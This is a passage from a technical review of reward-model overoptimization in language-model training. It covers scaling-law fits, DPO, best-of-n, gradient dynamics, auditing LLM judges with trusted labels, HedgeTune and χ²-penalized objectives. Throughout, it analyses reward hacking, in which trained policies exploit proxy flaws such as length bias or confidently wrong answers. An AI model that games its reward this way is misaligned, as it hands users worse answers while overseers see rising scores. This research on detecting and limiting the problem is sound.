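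Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between α and the slope of the proxy reward to independent noise. They attribute β mostly to the proxy's failure on answers unlike those in its training data, for example when it keeps rewarding length after length stops helping, as in the earlier length model. The noise explanation is less secure. When quality and error are jointly normal, the gap is √2·(b + c)/√(a + b + 2c), where a and b are the variances of quality and error and c is their covariance, so it depends on the covariance as well as the noise. The gap is zero for a reward model that predicts quality optimally from limited information, however large its errors.

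Larger proxies had a smaller β, while α hardly changed with proxy size under reinforcement learning. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The main limitation is that the gold reward comes from a model. Gao and colleagues point out that their curves leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. If the gold model and its proxies overvalue the same feature, the shared part of the bias does not count as error.

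The earlier length model shows how much a length bias in the gold judge could matter. In that model, the proxy adds a bonus of 2L to true quality, where L is length. If the gold judge adds a bonus of L, the gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of 8.6 nats, but true quality peaks at 2.2 nats. By 8.6 nats, true quality has fallen from its peak of 0.84 to −0.16, barely above its pre-training value of −0.25.

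### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods skip the reward model and fit the language model directly to preference pairs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that these methods overoptimize too. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven penalty weights for each combination of model size and method. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the data set.

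The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With a weak KL constraint, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, the other formula from 2022, fitted about as well, so these data can't distinguish between the two.

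The curves should flatten somewhat because a win rate cannot exceed 100%, but that limit would not make them decline. It is still hard to infer much about error from these curves. The theory's straight line assumes that the developer optimizes one fixed proxy reward increasingly hard, and the points on these curves do not share one. A model trained with DPO defines its own implicit reward, β·log(π/π0), where β is the penalty weight, and is by definition the tilted policy for that reward. Changing β or training for longer therefore changes the implicit reward along with the policy.

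Rafailov and colleagues offer a different explanation for the decline. Preference data cover a tiny share of the possible answers, and the loss function barely constrains the others. Suppose a prompt has three equally likely answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the first two answers have equal probabilities, even if nearly all of the probability goes to the third, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial task, all three methods shifted probability to sequences missing from the data.

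Ordinary checks during training would not have caught the problem. The accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had almost no relation to the win rate under DPO and SLiC. The two were weakly related under IPO, but only because larger models did better on both.

### Whether a decline proves dependence

Kwa and colleagues took the 2022 curves as a sign that error depends on quality, because their theorem rules out overoptimization when error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and the reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. They suggested that answers with large errors may have features that people dislike.

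They gave two other explanations. A better search might find heavy tails in the open reward models. Or OpenAI's reward models, which produced the 2022 curves, might have heavy-tailed error even if the open ones do not.

The inference has another gap, because the theorem concerns the optimum under a KL penalty, while Gao and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, mostly without an explicit penalty. Under best-of-n, average V can decline even when the error is light-tailed and independent of V. Suppose V is standard normal and the error is 10 for one answer in a thousand, regardless of quality, and zero for the rest. At n = 100, the sample rarely contains an overrated answer, and the selected answer has an average V of 2.27. At n = 3,000, the selected answer is usually the best of a handful of overrated ones, so average V drops to 0.89. At n = 10,000, the sample contains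 about ten overrated answers, and average V recovers to 1.50. Under the tilted policy, average V would rise steadily throughout.

Independent error cannot cause such a decline if the logarithm of its density never curves upward, as with normally distributed error, because a higher score is then always evidence of higher quality. The error in the example violates this condition because it comes in two separate clumps. Clumps that large would have been visible in the scores that Kwa and colleagues plotted, so dependence between error and quality remains the more likely explanation for a large decline.

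Newer experiments make it less likely that the problem was specific to OpenAI's reward models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reports curves for open proxy reward models with 44 million parameters. The experimenters trained these proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, with either clean labels or 25% random label noise, and repeated each run with four random seeds. The gold reward came from AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. Each proxy scored 12,600 existing answers to each of 800 prompts, and the experimenters calculated the average gold reward of the answer that the proxy scored highest among n. No language model was trained on the scores, so a training algorithm could not have caused any decline in gold reward.

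In many runs, the gold reward rose and then fell. This pattern was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. In other runs, the gold reward declined from the start, so the proxy's scores did not help in choosing between answers. In a few runs, it fell or stayed flat and then rose at large n, a pattern the paper calls "reward grokking".

These differences between runs suggest that much of the error came from the particular training sample. Random label noise affects good and bad answers alike, so with unlimited data it would compress the scores but keep their order. With 10,000 pairs, a small network can fit chance patterns that don't reflect quality. Its errors may then correlate with quality within a prompt even if the judges had no bias. However, the proxies were very small, and the gold reward was again a model's score.

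### How the peak depends on the amount of data

The amount of preference data also limits how high the gold reward can rise. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues derived a bound that combines this limit with the one from KL divergence:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit is the √KL bound. The second follows because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. A policy can do no better than pick the best of these, and the best of N independent normal draws averages at most √(2·log N) standard deviations above the mean.

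The model assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed and independent across answers. Knowing that one long answer is good therefore doesn't help predict whether another long answer is good, and the model does not include a judge's bias toward length. All of the error comes from missing or noisy comparisons.

In the proof, the proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so its error is that of the best possible prediction from that data. The average proxy reward therefore equals the average gold reward under any policy. Optimizing harder stops raising the average gold reward once the information in the comparisons is used up, but it never lowers it. The model explains why the gain is limited, but the decline that Gao and colleagues measured must have some further cause.

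To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold judge. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. They also calculated the tilted policy exactly on the same answers.

The peak was nearly linear in √(log M). For the smallest proxy with clean labels, R² was 0.992 for best-of-n and 0.991 for the tilted policy. When about a third of the preference labels were reversed, R² for the two smaller proxies was between 0.947 and 0.963. The near-identical results for best-of-n and tilting support using either to study reward error separately from training.

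The exact form of the law is less certain because the 500-fold increase in data raised √(log M) by only 40%, and over that range √(log M) and log M are almost linearly related. For the smallest proxy, log M fit about as well as √(log M), but the square root fit better in statistical tests for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The largest n corresponds to 8.0 nats, so at 300,000 comparisons the data would be the tighter limit only if p were below about 0.5%.

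Under either form, more data raises the best attainable gold reward very slowly, and a developer should let the KL budget grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The law describes only the peak, so it does not predict how steeply the gold reward falls beyond it.

### Why training departs from the exact optimum

Reinforcement learning does not follow the tilted policy closely. Gao and colleagues found that it used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to reach peak gold reward and to decline from it. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, which adds divergence without changing quality. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

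"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested different KL penalties. At a given KL divergence, a stronger penalty increased the proxy reward but not the gold reward, so its effect on quality was the same as stopping training early. This result may depend on the training settings, according to the paper.

Shang and colleagues analyze one reason for the gap. In the simplest version of their model, there is one prompt, no KL penalty, and a separate adjustable weight for each answer. Gradient training changes the logarithm of an answer's weight at the rate

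π(y)·(U(y) − E[U]).

As η increases, the tilted policy raises this logarithm at the rate U(y), however common the answer is. In gradient training, the rate is proportional to π(y), so training favors answers that are already common.

In the example about the color of the sky, the correct answer B starts at 35% and scores 3, and the confident wrong answer C starts at 5% and scores 4. B initially gains weight faster than C despite its lower score, at a rate of 0.40 compared with 0.11. In the numerical solution, average utility peaks at about 2.75, when B makes up 90% of the output, C makes up 6%, and the KL divergence is 0.77 nats. The tilted policy has an average utility of 1.89 at that divergence and never exceeds 2.01 at any divergence. With further gradient training, C slowly takes over and utility falls toward zero.

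Gradient training and the tilted policy use the same reward model, with the same errors, so the height of a measured peak depends as much on the optimizer as on the reward model. If the correct answer had been rare and the wrong one common, gradient training would have done worse than the tilted policy.

Under gradient training, the effect of an error depends on the answer's true quality, its score and how common it is at the start.

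| Error in the score | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but below the policy's initial average score | The answer is not the best one | Usually harmless |
| Wrong for an answer the policy almost never gives | Training time is limited | Harmless |
| Too low for a mediocre answer | It starts out more common than the best answer | Can speed up improvement |
| Mediocre for a bad answer | It starts out more common than the best answer | Can slow improvement |
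| Higher for a bad answer than for the best one | None | Can lower true utility |

The condition on training time in the second row matters because, in the proof, the threshold below which an initial probability counts as negligible shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. The confident wrong answer about the sky does little harm early in training but eventually ruins the policy.

The beneficial errors in the third row keep the policy from concentrating on a mediocre answer. If it does concentrate there, the gradient almost vanishes and the best answer has to recover from a tiny probability. Let ε be the best answer's initial probability. Ignoring constant factors, Shang and colleagues prove that training takes at least ε^(−14/13) units of time on the accurate reward and at most ε^(−1) when the mediocre answer is underrated. The ratio of these bounds grows without limit as ε shrinks,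 but slowly, and is only about 3 when ε is one in a million.

A similar effect appeared in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. Before training, it already satisfied one much more often than the other. With half credit for each constraint, the model sometimes learned only the easier one, while a reward given only for satisfying both taught it both. But for some other pairs of constraints, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

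### Predicting the results of training

Developers usually choose a reward model by how often it scores the preferred answer highest, which counts every mistake equally. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy that ignores a mistake if all the rejected answers score below the average for the language model's answers to that prompt. Gradient training is unlikely to favor answers that score below this average. The measure has to be calculated separately for each language model.

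In one experiment, four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families were trained with each of 13 reward models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually lost less of the possible improvement than choosing the one with the highest ordinary accuracy. The results were similar when a GPT model judged the answers.

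Accuracy still predicted improvement poorly, with a rank correlation that stayed below 0.4 for every version of the measure and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to answers that the language model rarely produces did not consistently help. Accuracy on the public benchmark RewardBench 2 predicted improvement much less well than accuracy on prompts from the training run, so a developer who relies on a published ranking may well pick the wrong reward model.

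## Measuring the dependence and correcting for it

To find out whether a reward model's errors depend on quality, a developer needs more careful judgments of a sample of answers, for example from experts with time to check the facts, because the model's scores alone don't show it. A few hundred of these labels are usually enough to estimate how quality changes with the score on average, and to correct a trained model's average score. They give much less information about the rare answers with the highest scores, which matter most under strong optimization.

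### Regressing quality on the score

The developer samples several answers to each prompt from the reference policy and obtains a score U and a trusted label T for each answer. The developer then regresses T on U with a separate constant for each prompt, so the fit uses only differences within prompts. The slope of a straight-line fit estimates the reliability ratio λ, and a flexible fit estimates the shape of the calibration curve m(u). With only a few labels per prompt, the developer must assume this shape is similar across prompts.

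Experts make mistakes too. Let T = V + w, where the noise w is unrelated to both quality and the score. Like noise in payroll records, it makes the error look mean-reverting, because it enters both the label T and the measured error U − T. But as Bound and Krueger point out, such noise does not bias the slope of the label on the score:

Cov(T, U)/Var(U) = Cov(V, U)/Var(U) = λ.

The difference is visible in the earlier network that detects length but not mistakes and was trained on labels with a two-point bonus for length. Its error has zero covariance with quality, and its λ is 0.5. Suppose each expert label is one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability.

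| Slope | Exact labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Label on score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Score on label | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Apparent error on label | 0.00 | −0.33 |

If two experts label each answer independently, the developer can remove the false mean reversion. The covariance of U − T₁ with T₂ equals Cov(X, V), because each label's noise enters only one side of the covariance. The covariance of T₁ and T₂ estimates Var(V), which also shows how reliable the labels are. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) proposes a standard for reporting judge scores that includes the reliability of the human labels and the judge's average bias.

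None of this helps if the experts share the reward model's bias. If they added one point for length themselves, the slope of label on score would be 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the reward model would look better than it is.

The developer can use scores to choose which answers to label. Labeling more of the high-scoring answers does not change the average quality at any score, so the estimate of m(u) remains correct. If m(u) is not a straight line, the developer needs to reweight the sample to get the λ of the reference policy. Choosing answers by their quality, however, distorts the estimates. When Bound and Krueger used only men who earned less than the taxable maximum, the implied λ for 1977 was 0.85 instead of 0.97.

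The developer checks for errors of unequal size by comparing the spread of the errors at different levels of quality. In the example, the average error is +1. The best and worst answers have that error, while the errors of the two in between are two points above or below it. Label noise inflates the spread at every level, but the average of the product (U − T₁)(U − T₂) gives the mean squared error without that noise. A third label can sort the answers by quality without reusing the noise in the first two. For the exact optimum of KL-regularized training, m(u) already includes the effect of unequal errors. The check is still useful at high scores where there are few labels, because larger errors among bad answers are a reason to expect the curve to bend down there.

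### Two judges can agree and both be wrong

Developers may try to use fewer labels by comparing two automated judges. Suppose that true quality has a variance of 1. Each judge adds the same length bonus, which has a variance of 0.5 and is unrelated to quality, and its own noise, also with a variance of 0.5. Each judge's scores then have a variance of 2, and the two judges' scores have a covariance of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.75. If the errors were classical and independent of each other, this correlation would equal λ. The true λ is only 0.5, and the correlation is higher because both judges add the same length bonus.

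Economists often use a second measurement as an instrument, meaning a variable that is related to the true value but not to the error in the first measurement. Consider again the effect b of quality on how often users return, Y = a + bV + e, where e is unrelated to either judge's score. With the second judge as an instrument for the first, the estimate is

Cov(Y, U₂)/Cov(U₁, U₂) = b·Cov(V, U₂)/(Cov(V, U₂) + Cov(X₁, U₂)).

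The instrumental-variables estimate equals b only if the first judge's error X₁ is uncorrelated with the second judge's score. In the example, the shared bonus makes their covariance 0.5, so the estimate is 0.67b. Ordinary regression on the first judge's score gives 0.5b. Li (2025) derives the same bias in a more general form in *Assessing Measurement Error in Linear Instrumental Variables Models*, and warns that no formal theory supports the common practice of trusting a result because it is similar under several measures.

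Language models share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation may come from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. If three judges' errors had equal variances and a correlation of 0.77, averaging their scores would reduce the error variance by only 15%, versus 67% for independent errors.

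Choosing judges from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer to almost every question that both got wrong. The errors of more accurate models also tended to be more strongly correlated, so a more accurate judge may not be a better instrument.

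Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, reject using one prompt to a language model as an instrument for another because the resulting labels are correlated. They expect similar problems between models with overlapping training data. They advise collecting a small validation sample.

Instruments can also introduce bias where there was none, as Hyslop and Imbens show for reports that are optimal predictions. Suppose quality is the sum of correctness, completeness and clarity, which are independent and each have a variance of 1. One judge observes correctness and completeness, the other completeness and clarity, and each reports its best guess of quality. Regressing Y on the first judge's score gives exactly b, because optimal prediction error leaves λ at 1. Using the second judge's score as an instrument gives 2b, because that score has a covariance of 2 with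 quality but only 1 with the first judge's score. The judges' errors are independent, but the first judge's error is correlated with the second judge's score because the first judge misses clarity and the second observes it.

### Bounds and identification without trusted labels

A second measurement can still give useful bounds if the error is mean-reverting. Suppose each judge's average score rises by 1 − k points per point of quality, with k between 0 and 1, and the rest of its error is independent noise. Using one judge's score as an instrument for the other's gives b/(1 − k), which is too high. Ordinary regression gives λb, which is too low if λ is below 1, so in that case the true effect, b, lies between the two estimates. With Var(V) = 1, k = 0.2 and a noise variance of 0.5, the bounds are 0.70b and 1.25b.

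Both assumptions can fail. As Li notes, an early result of this kind requires the error to be negatively correlated with the true value and uncorrelated with the other variables in the regression. A length bonus can make the correlation with the true value positive when longer answers are better. Mean reversion can be strong enough to push λ above 1, as in Bound and Krueger's 1976 data for men. If 0.3 of the noise variance in the example came from a bonus that both judges shared, the instrumental-variable estimate would be 0.85b. Both estimates would then be too low, so the true effect would lie outside the bounds.

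Li's own bounds allow the error to be correlated with the true value, the instrument and the other variables. The researcher only has to limit how far the average report can deviate from the true value, for example to within 10% in every subgroup. The bounds are

b_IV/((1 + α)/l − α/h) ≤ b ≤ b_IV/((1 + α)/h − α/l),

where b_IV is the instrumental estimate, assumed positive, and l and h are the lowest and highest ratios of average report to true value. The number α is larger when the products of report and instrument more often have the wrong sign. With l = 0.9, h = 1.1 and α = 0.5, the true effect lies between 0.83 and 1.24 times b_IV. This works for years of schooling, Li's application, because zero years has a clear meaning. Reward model scores have an arbitrary zero, so an error of 10% has no meaning until trusted labels fix the scale.

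With more measurements, researchers can sometimes recover the whole distribution of the true value. *Measurement systems* (Schennach, 2021) reviews such methods, including Hu and Schennach's method for non-classical error. It requires several measurements whose errors are independent of each other at a given true value, and whose distributions change enough with the true value to distinguish its levels. For at least one measurement, some known feature of its distribution at each true value, such as the mean, median or mode, must also equal that value. Without this restriction, a stretched or otherwise relabeled version of V would fit the data equally well.

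A biased judge can meet the centering restriction. Suppose it scores short answers correctly and gives long ones two extra points. Long answers become more common as quality rises, but never exceed 40% of answers at any quality level. The average error then rises with quality, but the median and mode of the scores at each level still equal the true quality. According to Schennach, the median and mode meet the restriction in Bound and Krueger's earnings data. Among men below the taxable maximum, 12% reported exactly the amount on record.

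Independence is a bigger obstacle for language model judges. Among answers of equal quality, two judges that favor length will both tend to score the longer ones higher. A researcher could compare only answers of similar length, but the judges may also share a preference for confidence or lists. The researcher would still have to show that the median or mode of a judge's scores equals true quality, which again requires trusted labels.

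### Correcting a policy's average score

Trusted labels are most straightforward to use when the developer wants to know how good a model's answers are on average. A judge scores many answers, an expert labels a small random sample from the same policy, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error in that sample:

estimated V = (average U over N answers) − (average of U − T over m audited answers).

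Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for any N and m when a judge gives right-or-wrong verdicts. The judge's error can depend on quality in any way, because the audit measures the average error directly. Label noise that averages zero doesn't bias the estimate, but a bias in the labels shifts it by the same amount.

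Suppose that a judge accepts 74% of 10,000 answers, for an average score of 0.74. In a separate random sample of 400, the expert labels are 0.09 lower than the judge's scores on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.45. The estimate is 0.74 − 0.09 = 0.65. Right-or-wrong scores with an average of 0.74 have a standard deviation of 0.44, so the standard error is

√(0.44²/10,000 + 0.45²/400) = 0.023.

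The 95% interval runs from about 0.605 to 0.695. An interval based only on the judge's scores would be much narrower, from 0.731 to 0.749, but it would ignore the judge's bias. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the audit, so scoring a million more answers with the judge would hardly narrow the interval.

The judge contributes surprisingly little here. The 400 expert labels by themselves would give a standard error of 0.024. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight ω, which the developer estimates from the data:

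estimated V = average T + ω·(average U over N − average U over m).

The best weight, ω, is the slope of label on score multiplied by N/(N + m). In the example the slope is 0.565, so ω is 0.54 and the standard error falls to 0.021. Adding about 140 expert labels would reduce the standard error by the same amount as using the judge's scores.

Very small audits can be unreliable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered inference sometimes does worse than ordinary methods when labels are very scarce, so its software requires at least 15 labels. With its corrections, the false positive rate stayed close to the intended level across about 3.7 million simulated tests where no real difference existed, even when several judge biases combined. But 15 labels would give a standard error of about 0.12 in the example, which is too large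 for most comparisons between models.

The calculation also assumes that the audited answers are independent. If the 400 answers came from 100 prompts, and errors on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, the audit's standard error would rise from 0.023 to 0.031. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* therefore recommends intervals that account for this clustering. It also recommends confirming the result on new labels if developers used the first set to choose the judge or its prompt.

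Ludwig and colleagues tested the same kind of correction on regressions. Language models labeled the policy area of bills in the US Congress, and the researchers related these labels to facts such as the sponsor's party. Trained annotators had labeled all the bills, so the researchers knew the right result. In each simulation, they drew 5,000 bills and used the annotators' labels for only 250 of them. From those 250, they estimated how the language model's errors varied with, for example, the sponsor's party, and subtracted that estimate from the regression result.

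Without the correction, most combinations of question, model and prompt gave substantially biased results. The correction made the estimates reliably unbiased, and their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The corrected estimates were also always more accurate on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. The results were similar with 125 labels.

To compare two policies, a developer can apply the method with the policy in place of the sponsor's party. The corrected improvement is the difference in average score minus the difference in average error. If the developer audited 400 answers for each policy, as in the earlier example, the standard error of the comparison would be 0.032, so a three-point improvement would be hard to detect.

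### Why the audit must include the trained policy's answers

A correction estimated before training can fail afterward, because training changes which errors are common. Suppose training raises the judge's average score in the example from 0.74 to 0.84. Subtracting the old error of 0.09 gives 0.75, an apparent improvement of ten points over the earlier 0.65. But a new audit of 400 answers from the trained policy finds an average error of 0.21, so true quality is 0.63, slightly lower than before. The change in error is 0.12, almost four standard errors if the spread of the errors has not changed.

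Adjusting for the judge's error rates does not avoid this problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects measured accuracy using the judge's sensitivity, the share of right answers it accepts, and specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a model with 50% accuracy appears to have 60%, and one with 90% appears to have 84%. A developer who knows these rates can work backward to the true accuracy. But these rates can change with the policy, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where people approved more of the wrong answers after the policy was trained.

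In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use a small labeled sample to convert a cheap judge's scores into predicted labels. For each new policy, they then label a few of its answers and test whether the predictions are right on average. If the predictions fail this test, the developer has to recalibrate the judge or stop reporting an absolute level of quality for that policy.

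The experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies, with GPT-5 providing the trusted labels. The original calibration worked for a copy of the base policy, a stronger model and a model with a different prompt. For a deliberately unhelpful policy, the predicted labels were too high by an average of 0.31. In 50 repetitions, 95% intervals based on the cheap judge's raw scores never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The experiment measures how well the method recovers GPT-5's judgments and doesn't test it against human judgments.

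The unhelpful policy was also an easy case to detect. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.45, a developer would need about 635 labels for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05. A judge can also pass the test because its errors cancel, for example if it overrates long answers and underrates short ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the average error within each tenth of the score range. They also added answer length to the calibration, which made the ranking of policies more accurate. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects a judge for many groups of answers at once, such as long answers or those from the judge's own model family. The method reduced the bias even for groups the developers had not specified, and the judge predicted human preferences more accurately.

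Reweighting old labeled answers to resemble the trained policy's output is rarely a good substitute for labeling new ones. If scores are normally distributed and training reaches the tilted policy, n reweighted labels provide about as much information as n·exp(−2·KL) new labels. At a KL divergence of 2 nats, 400 reweighted labels are equivalent to about seven new ones. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, reweighted answers ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, no better than chance. The base policy had rarely written the kinds of answers typical of the other policies.

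### Setting the optimization strength with HedgeTune

Paired scores and trusted labels can also help determine how hard to optimize. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm for methods that choose among several answers from the reference policy. HedgeTune searches for the point where slightly more optimization no longer changes average true quality.

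For best-of-n sampling, let q be the chosen answer's percentile among the reference policy's scores, from 0 to 1, and r(q) the average true quality at that percentile. The density of q is n·q^(n−1), so average quality is the integral of r(q)·n·q^(n−1). Setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives the condition

∫ r(q)·(1 + n·log q)·q^(n−1) dq = 0.

HedgeTune takes answers that have both proxy scores and trusted labels, and converts the proxy scores to percentiles. It estimates the integral from the percentiles and labels, solves numerically for the n at which the integral is zero, and rounds that n to a whole number.

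Suppose that an answer at score quantile q has true quality r(q) = q − q⁹⁸/2. Quality then rises with the score for about 96% of answers and falls steeply over the top 4%, to 0.5 at the highest score. The average quality under best-of-n is n/(n + 1) − n/(2(n + 98)). Its derivative is zero at n = 15.2, so HedgeTune would choose n = 15. Average quality is 0.49 for one random answer, 0.87 at n = 15 and 0.54 at n = 1,000.

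One of HedgeTune's two other versions is for soft best-of-n, which draws a fixed number of answers, n, and picks one at random, with probabilities that increase exponentially with the score. This version tunes how strongly the choice favors high scores. The paper gives the condition as zero covariance between true quality and percentile among the chosen answers, which is exact only for very large n. For smaller n, the covariance within each set of candidates, averaged over sets, must be zero, so the algorithm compares each answer with others in its own set. With n = 1, for example, changing the strength has no effect, whatever the covariance, because there is only one answer to pick.

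Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and keeps the highest-scoring one. If scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the tilted policy's at the same average proxy reward. Tuning μ is therefore almost the same as tuning the tilted policy's η when the reward is the score's percentile.

The researchers first tested HedgeTune on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made the proxy equal to true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. When this reversal affected the top 5% of answers, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onward. They then used the small trained proxies described earlier, treating another reward model's scores as the true reward. HedgeTune found the peak in cases where true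 reward rose and then fell, but when the proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was not to optimize at all.

The choice of n depends heavily on the highest scores. In the invented example, quality declines only in the top 4%, so a random sample of 400 answers would include about 16 from that range. A developer should therefore label more of the high-scoring answers and weight them to correct for the oversampling. Solving for a single zero can also miss the best n if quality rises and falls more than once. Estimating average quality at every candidate n avoids this problem and takes little computation.

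Labels on the reference policy's answers are enough for HedgeTune, because best-of-n only selects among that policy's answers and leaves the average quality at each score unchanged. Reinforcement learning can produce answers that the reference policy almost never gives, so a developer would need to label new answers at several points during training and stop when their estimated quality no longer rises.

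## Training objectives that do not assume independent error

Developers can also use trusted labels to estimate r, the correlation between proxy reward and true utility among the reference policy's answers. Even if they know nothing else about the error, they can choose a training objective that limits the harm.

### What a known correlation guarantees

Let Ũ and Ṽ be the proxy reward and the true utility, shifted and scaled so that each has mean zero and variance one under the reference policy. Their covariance is then r, and true utility can be written as

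Ṽ = r·Ũ + √(1 − r²)·W.

W is the part of true utility that a linear function of the scores does not explain. Solving for W shows that it has mean zero and variance one and is uncorrelated with Ũ.

For a trained policy π, let h(y) = π(y)/π0(y) be the factor by which training changed the probability of answer y. The average of W after training is E0[hW], which equals E0[(h − 1)W] because W averages zero under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

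|Eπ[W]| ≤ √E0[(h − 1)²]·√E0[W²] = √χ²,

where χ² = E0[(h − 1)²] is the chi-squared divergence of π from π0. It follows that

Eπ[Ṽ] ≥ r·Eπ[Ũ] − √(1 − r²)·√χ².

The error may depend on quality in any way that is consistent with r.

For an exact tilted policy, the W term can be zero. Because h depends only on the score, Eπ[W] = E0[h·E0[W | U]], which is zero if W averages zero at every score. This happens when the calibration curve is a straight line, as in the jointly normal case. If W is only uncorrelated with the score, the curve can still bend, and the W term need not be zero. In the example about the color of the sky, r is 0.65, but the curve rises and then falls, and the W term eventually outweighs the other term.

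### Why the penalty is χ² and not KL

A correlation limits the variance of W but not its extremes. Suppose W is −1,000 for one answer in a million and almost zero for the rest, which gives a variance of one. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, but it lowers the average of W by 10 standard deviations. Its χ² is 100, so this loss equals the bound √χ² = 10. If the bad answer is rarer and worse, the loss can be arbitrarily large at the same KL divergence. The earlier bound could use KL only because sub-Gaussian error makes such extremes exponentially rare.

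The χ² penalty also leads to a simpler optimum. Maximizing E[U] − χ²/(2c) gives

h(y) = 1 + c·(U(y) − E0[U]),

as long as no weight is negative. The gain in V is E0[(h − 1)V] = c·Cov0(U, V), so it depends on nothing but the covariance, and any positive correlation guarantees an improvement. At c = 1, an answer that scores 10 points above average becomes 11 times as likely. Under the KL penalty with η = 1, its weight relative to an average answer would rise by a factor of 22,000.

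In the sky example with c = 1, the good answer B makes up 75% of the output and average utility is 2.35. The tilted policy's average utility never exceeds 2.01. Utility rises until c = 1.18, where the vague answer A disappears. After that, the confident wrong answer C replaces some of B and utility falls. The χ² penalty therefore allows overoptimization too, but only after a larger improvement. It helps here because the highest-scoring answer is rare and bad. If that answer were the best one, the linear weights would limit a useful change.

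*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) applied the idea to preference data with χPO, a method that replaces DPO's implicit reward, β·log h, with β·(h + log h). According to *SquareχPO* (2025), the added h term makes the method pessimistic about answers that the data cover poorly. χPO's guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy it is compared with, while DPO's requires coverage of every policy that training might consider.

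### The correlated-proxy theorem

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied reinforcement learning in general, including traffic control and medical dosing, in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a reward an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. They define reward hacking as optimizing a policy for the proxy and getting a lower true reward than the reference policy does. This is a stricter test than overoptimization. In the sky example, utility starts to fall at η = 0.83 but stays above its original level until about η = 1.7.

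Their theorem covers any policy that avoids everything the reference policy never does. In the notation above, it reads

Eπ[Ṽ] ≥ (1/r)·(Eπ[Ũ] − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

The proof splits the proxy into a multiple of the true reward and a remainder, instead of the other way round, and applies the same inequality. For a fixed policy, the bound increases with the correlation r despite its factor of 1/r. Its derivative with respect to r has the sign of √χ²/√(1 − r²) − Eπ[Ũ], which is positive because the gain in Ũ cannot exceed √χ².

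Maximizing the bound means maximizing

E[U] − SD(U)·√(1 − r²)·√χ².

In the sky example, this objective gives 81% B and 19% C, with an average utility of 2.42. The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.47, and the true gain is 0.77.

The bound is positive exactly when Eπ[Ũ]/√χ² exceeds √(1 − r²). This ratio is the correlation between h and the score under the reference policy. Training is therefore guaranteed to help if the squared correlations of the score with quality and with h sum to more than one.

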